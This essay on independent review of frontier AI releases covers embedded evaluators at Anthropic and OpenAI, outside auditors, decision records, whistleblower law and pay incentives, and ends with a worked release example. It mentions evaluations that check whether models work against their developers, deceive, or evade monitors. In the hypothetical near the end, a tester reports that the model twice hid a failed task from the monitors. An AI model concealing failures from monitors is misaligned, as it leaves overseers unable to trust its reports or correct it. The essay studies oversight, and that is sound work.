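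Kaplan's objections are much stronger against using perplexity as the only limit than against using it as a trigger for further tests. Companies could agree that if a model's perplexity falls below a certain level, they must run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before they continue training it. Models above that level would still take any tests they would otherwise face. Companies could add a separate trigger based on the amount of reinforcement learning. Someone outside the companies would need to hold the test text and measure perplexity, because the text would have to stay secret from the companies.

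## Giving the decision to people with less at stake

A stop criterion protects a company from a model's champion only if someone other than the champion judges whether the model has met it. When researchers tested ways of getting executives to drop a failing product, bringing in a new decision-maker was one of the two that worked best. AI companies now have several kinds of independent reviewer, but few of these reviewers have the authority to make decisions.

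A reviewer may be able to see the evidence, publish a view of it, delay a release or stop it. Having one of these powers doesn't guarantee the others. A board may be able to cancel a model without having read any test transcripts, and an evaluator who has read thousands of them may be unable to delay the release.

| Reviewer | See | Publish | Delay | Stop | Money | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
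| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | Can only recommend it | No | OpenAI pays them | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Yes | No known duty to | Yes | Yes | The Foundation owns part of OpenAI | The Foundation |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access | Yes, with redactions | No | No | No fee, but free use of models | Anthropic can end the access |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Selected material | Yes, with redactions | No | No | OpenAI covers computing; at least one takes no fee | OpenAI can end the access |
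| Auditors under the White House accord | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | The companies hire them | Terms not public |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including any override | Yes | Yes, for listed actions | A fund that all the companies pay into | An independent body |

### Safety teams and board committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the test results early, but its members owe their jobs and their seats to the leaders they advise. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, is in a stronger position. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that this committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings as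 an observer but may not be a member of the board.

The committee still has something at stake, because the Foundation received about 26% of the company in the restructuring and so gains when a model sells well. There also appears to be no public case of the committee halting a release, so its power is untested.

Board members also depend on staff for information. If staff report only that a model passed its safety test, directors cannot know that it failed the first two attempts. An evaluator inside the company could tell them.

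### METR at Anthropic

Such a person is called an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

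Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built, but it cannot veto what METR publishes. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. However, Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

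METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

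Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that the company removed more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

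An older agreement gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that the company could have blocked their review altogether, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged that the public lost little from five redactions. How much readers lose seems to depend on the subject as well as the contract. A study of how quickly a company is improving its models is bound to contain more trade secrets than a critique of its safety argument.

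METR's access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of AI's speed-up to its research was to twofold, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's public risk report. That report, published in August, accurately described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

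In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it was assessing. The review could still correct the record, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic used those models over the summer.

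An earlier review was a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it also came too late to block a release. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned about the model since its release.

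### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check, for example, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice a model reasoning about doing so. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to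 help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The focus on training is sensible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

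OpenAI sees the Transluce report before publication and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. But the Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release, will get the complete findings, unedited by OpenAI's managers. This may matter more to the decision than the public version does.

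An unusual restriction in Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bars Apollo from publishing what it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but pressure from a champion or a senior manager often isn't recorded anywhere else. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting, OpenAI can keep that out of the report, but a bad result recorded in the training data would be much harder to hide.

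The companies had wanted still more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work. An engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a manager's mistake while a colleague is listening.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. There appear to be no published rules on what the auditors may see, what the companies may redact or how long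 they may delay a report. Some companies may count existing evaluators as their outside auditors, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling the accord.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too strict. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

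The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the central fund. It is also easier for a second team to remeasure a chimney than to repeat a judgement about an AI model. Still, the experiment provides much better evidence than exists for any current arrangement at an AI company, and it supports the pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

### Records of who decided and who objected

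Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a written record of every consequential decision, started before anyone acts on the decision. The record would name the people who supplied the evidence, the person who challenged the decision and the person who made it. It would include the challenge and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. It would also show whether the company could still stop or undo the decision and, later, what happened.

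An outside supervisor would read all of this. The public would get a summary naming the decision-maker but not the challenger, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. If the decision-maker had overridden a warning, the summary would include that. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through.

The proposal addresses a gap, since OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update left out who made the final decision and how strongly the testers objected. But a company could follow the proposal without changing much. Staff could write down the challenge after the decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, or a manager could split one large decision into many that each look too small to record.

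Making a named person responsible for the decision could also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by refusing very sick patients. They want any later review to ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered the warning, not whether the outcome was good. They examined fifty older mechanisms, from bank supervision to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They concede that the theories they draw on do not show that their own measures will work.

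### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report that the company has violated SB-53. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

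Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report at least once a month, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI replaced a cancelled model within about two months, which is less than a quarter, so directors could learn of a warning after the release it concerned.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, an omission that matters because OpenAI dismissed a researcher who was its contact with one such evaluator, METR. The European Union's whistleblower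 rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors.

These laws make it less expensive to speak. They do not oblige anyone to delay a release while the authorities look into a report.

### What companies pay people for

Suppose a manager will get a $200,000 bonus if a model launches this year. The manager privately thinks there is a 30% chance that outside testers will find a serious flaw. If the manager reports 30%, the company will postpone the launch until next year, and if the manager reports 5%, it will go ahead.

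The company tries to encourage honesty with a second bonus, which starts at $200,000 and shrinks as the squared error of the forecast grows. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 5% has one of about 0.27. Honesty adds only $12,500 to the expected forecasting bonus, so the manager still gains $187,500 on average by understating the risk. The forecasting bonus would have to start at $3.2 million to outweigh the launch bonus. A company that wants accurate forecasts should stop paying forecasters for launches instead of adding a small reward for accuracy.

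There is modest evidence that rewarding well-reasoned decisions avoids some of this trouble. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that students put less money into a losing product when they expected evaluators to judge how they had decided rather than how the product performed. But the students had no careers at stake, and a real manager might learn to write impressive reasons for whatever the champion wants.

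No public source appears to show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind treat launches, forecasts or objections when they award bonuses and promotions. Job advertisements in California must include a salary range, and listed companies must explain how they pay their top executives, but neither rule covers the criteria for promoting researchers.

Microsoft has disclosed more than most companies about tying pay to security, a goal related to safety. In 2024, after hackers had broken into government email accounts on its systems, it tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million, about half of what he was due. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, mostly because of shares. Similarly, if an AI company adjusted bonuses for safety but paid mainly in shares, everyone there would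 still gain from a successful launch.

### Reviewers who know too little or belong too much

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is neither independent nor large enough to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Similar ties might require an accountant to give up an audit.

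METR's published criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But in both of its reviews of the research-automation argument, METR accepted that the risk was low. That may well be correct, but it means nobody has seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous, and only a finding that stopped a launch would fully test its independence from Anthropic.

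Replacing METR with complete strangers would have a drawback, because few people outside the field could do the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing. A reviewer who tests only the model might miss what it can do with better tools. Companies and evaluators recruit from the same small group, so an evaluator may be reviewing a future employer. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially, yet it also uses Accenture, a consultancy that has partnered with it since 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

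Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that banks take an examiner's questions seriously because the examiner can follow them with a warning and then an order. Even the power to give orders is not always enough. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and years of concerns about it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

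### One release with a reviewer, a dissent and an audit

The hypothetical model has a 90% chance of earning $2 billion, $100 million still to be spent on it, and some chance of causing $100 billion of harm. It will sell steadily for six months before a better model replaces it. The product team wants to release it on 1 March and puts the chance of that harm at 0.5%.

In early February, a reviewer who holds no shares in the company and is paid from a common fund reads the test transcripts. The reviewer finds that the team tested the model with weak tools, and puts the chance at 2%. A junior tester reports in a written dissent that the model twice hid a failed task from the monitors. The review and the dissent go into the record before the decision, and the chief executive has to answer both in writing.

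The reviewer proposes waiting a month and spending $300 million on safeguards that would halve the risk. The wait would cost another $300 million in expected sales. If the reviewer's estimate is right, society comes out as follows:

| Choice | Expected result for society | Expected result for a company that counts a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release on 1 March | −$300 million | $1.5 billion |
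| Release a month later with safeguards | $100 million | $1.0 billion |
| Cancel | $0 | $0 |

The month's delay is the best choice for society, but it costs the company $500 million. If the reviewer can only publish a report, the company will wait only if it expects the report to cost it more than that in fines and lost customers or staff. If the reviewer can impose one 30-day delay, the company must wait, regardless of what its chief executive thinks of the estimate. To delay the release longer, the reviewer would have to persuade the board's safety committee.

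Evidence from outside AI, including the experiment with executives and the studies of mergers and drug projects, supports using a separate reviewer. The Gujarat audits support the common fund. There is much less evidence that a written dissent changes decisions, and no AI company is known to have given an outsider the power to delay a release.

Six months later, an auditor picks this decision at random from the year's records. No disaster has happened, but that is almost no evidence that the decision was good, because the chance of avoiding one was 99% with the safeguards and 98% without them. The auditor instead checks whether the team disclosed which tools it used, whether the chief executive answered the tester's point, and whether the tester has since lost pay or responsibility.

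The auditor also has to judge the reviewer, who would get the blame for a disaster but probably none for a needless delay. The extra month of testing and the safeguards together cost $600 million, so they are worthwhile only if the original risk is above 1.2%. A reviewer who demanded them for ten models with a risk of 0.5% would cost society a net $3.5 billion and might never hear a complaint. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long the independent check took, which would at least show which reviewers are slow. The company could also require the reviewer to forecast what the extra month will find. If the reviewer keeps predicting serious flaws that nobody finds, the body that appointed them should replace them, and the company should have no say in the choice.
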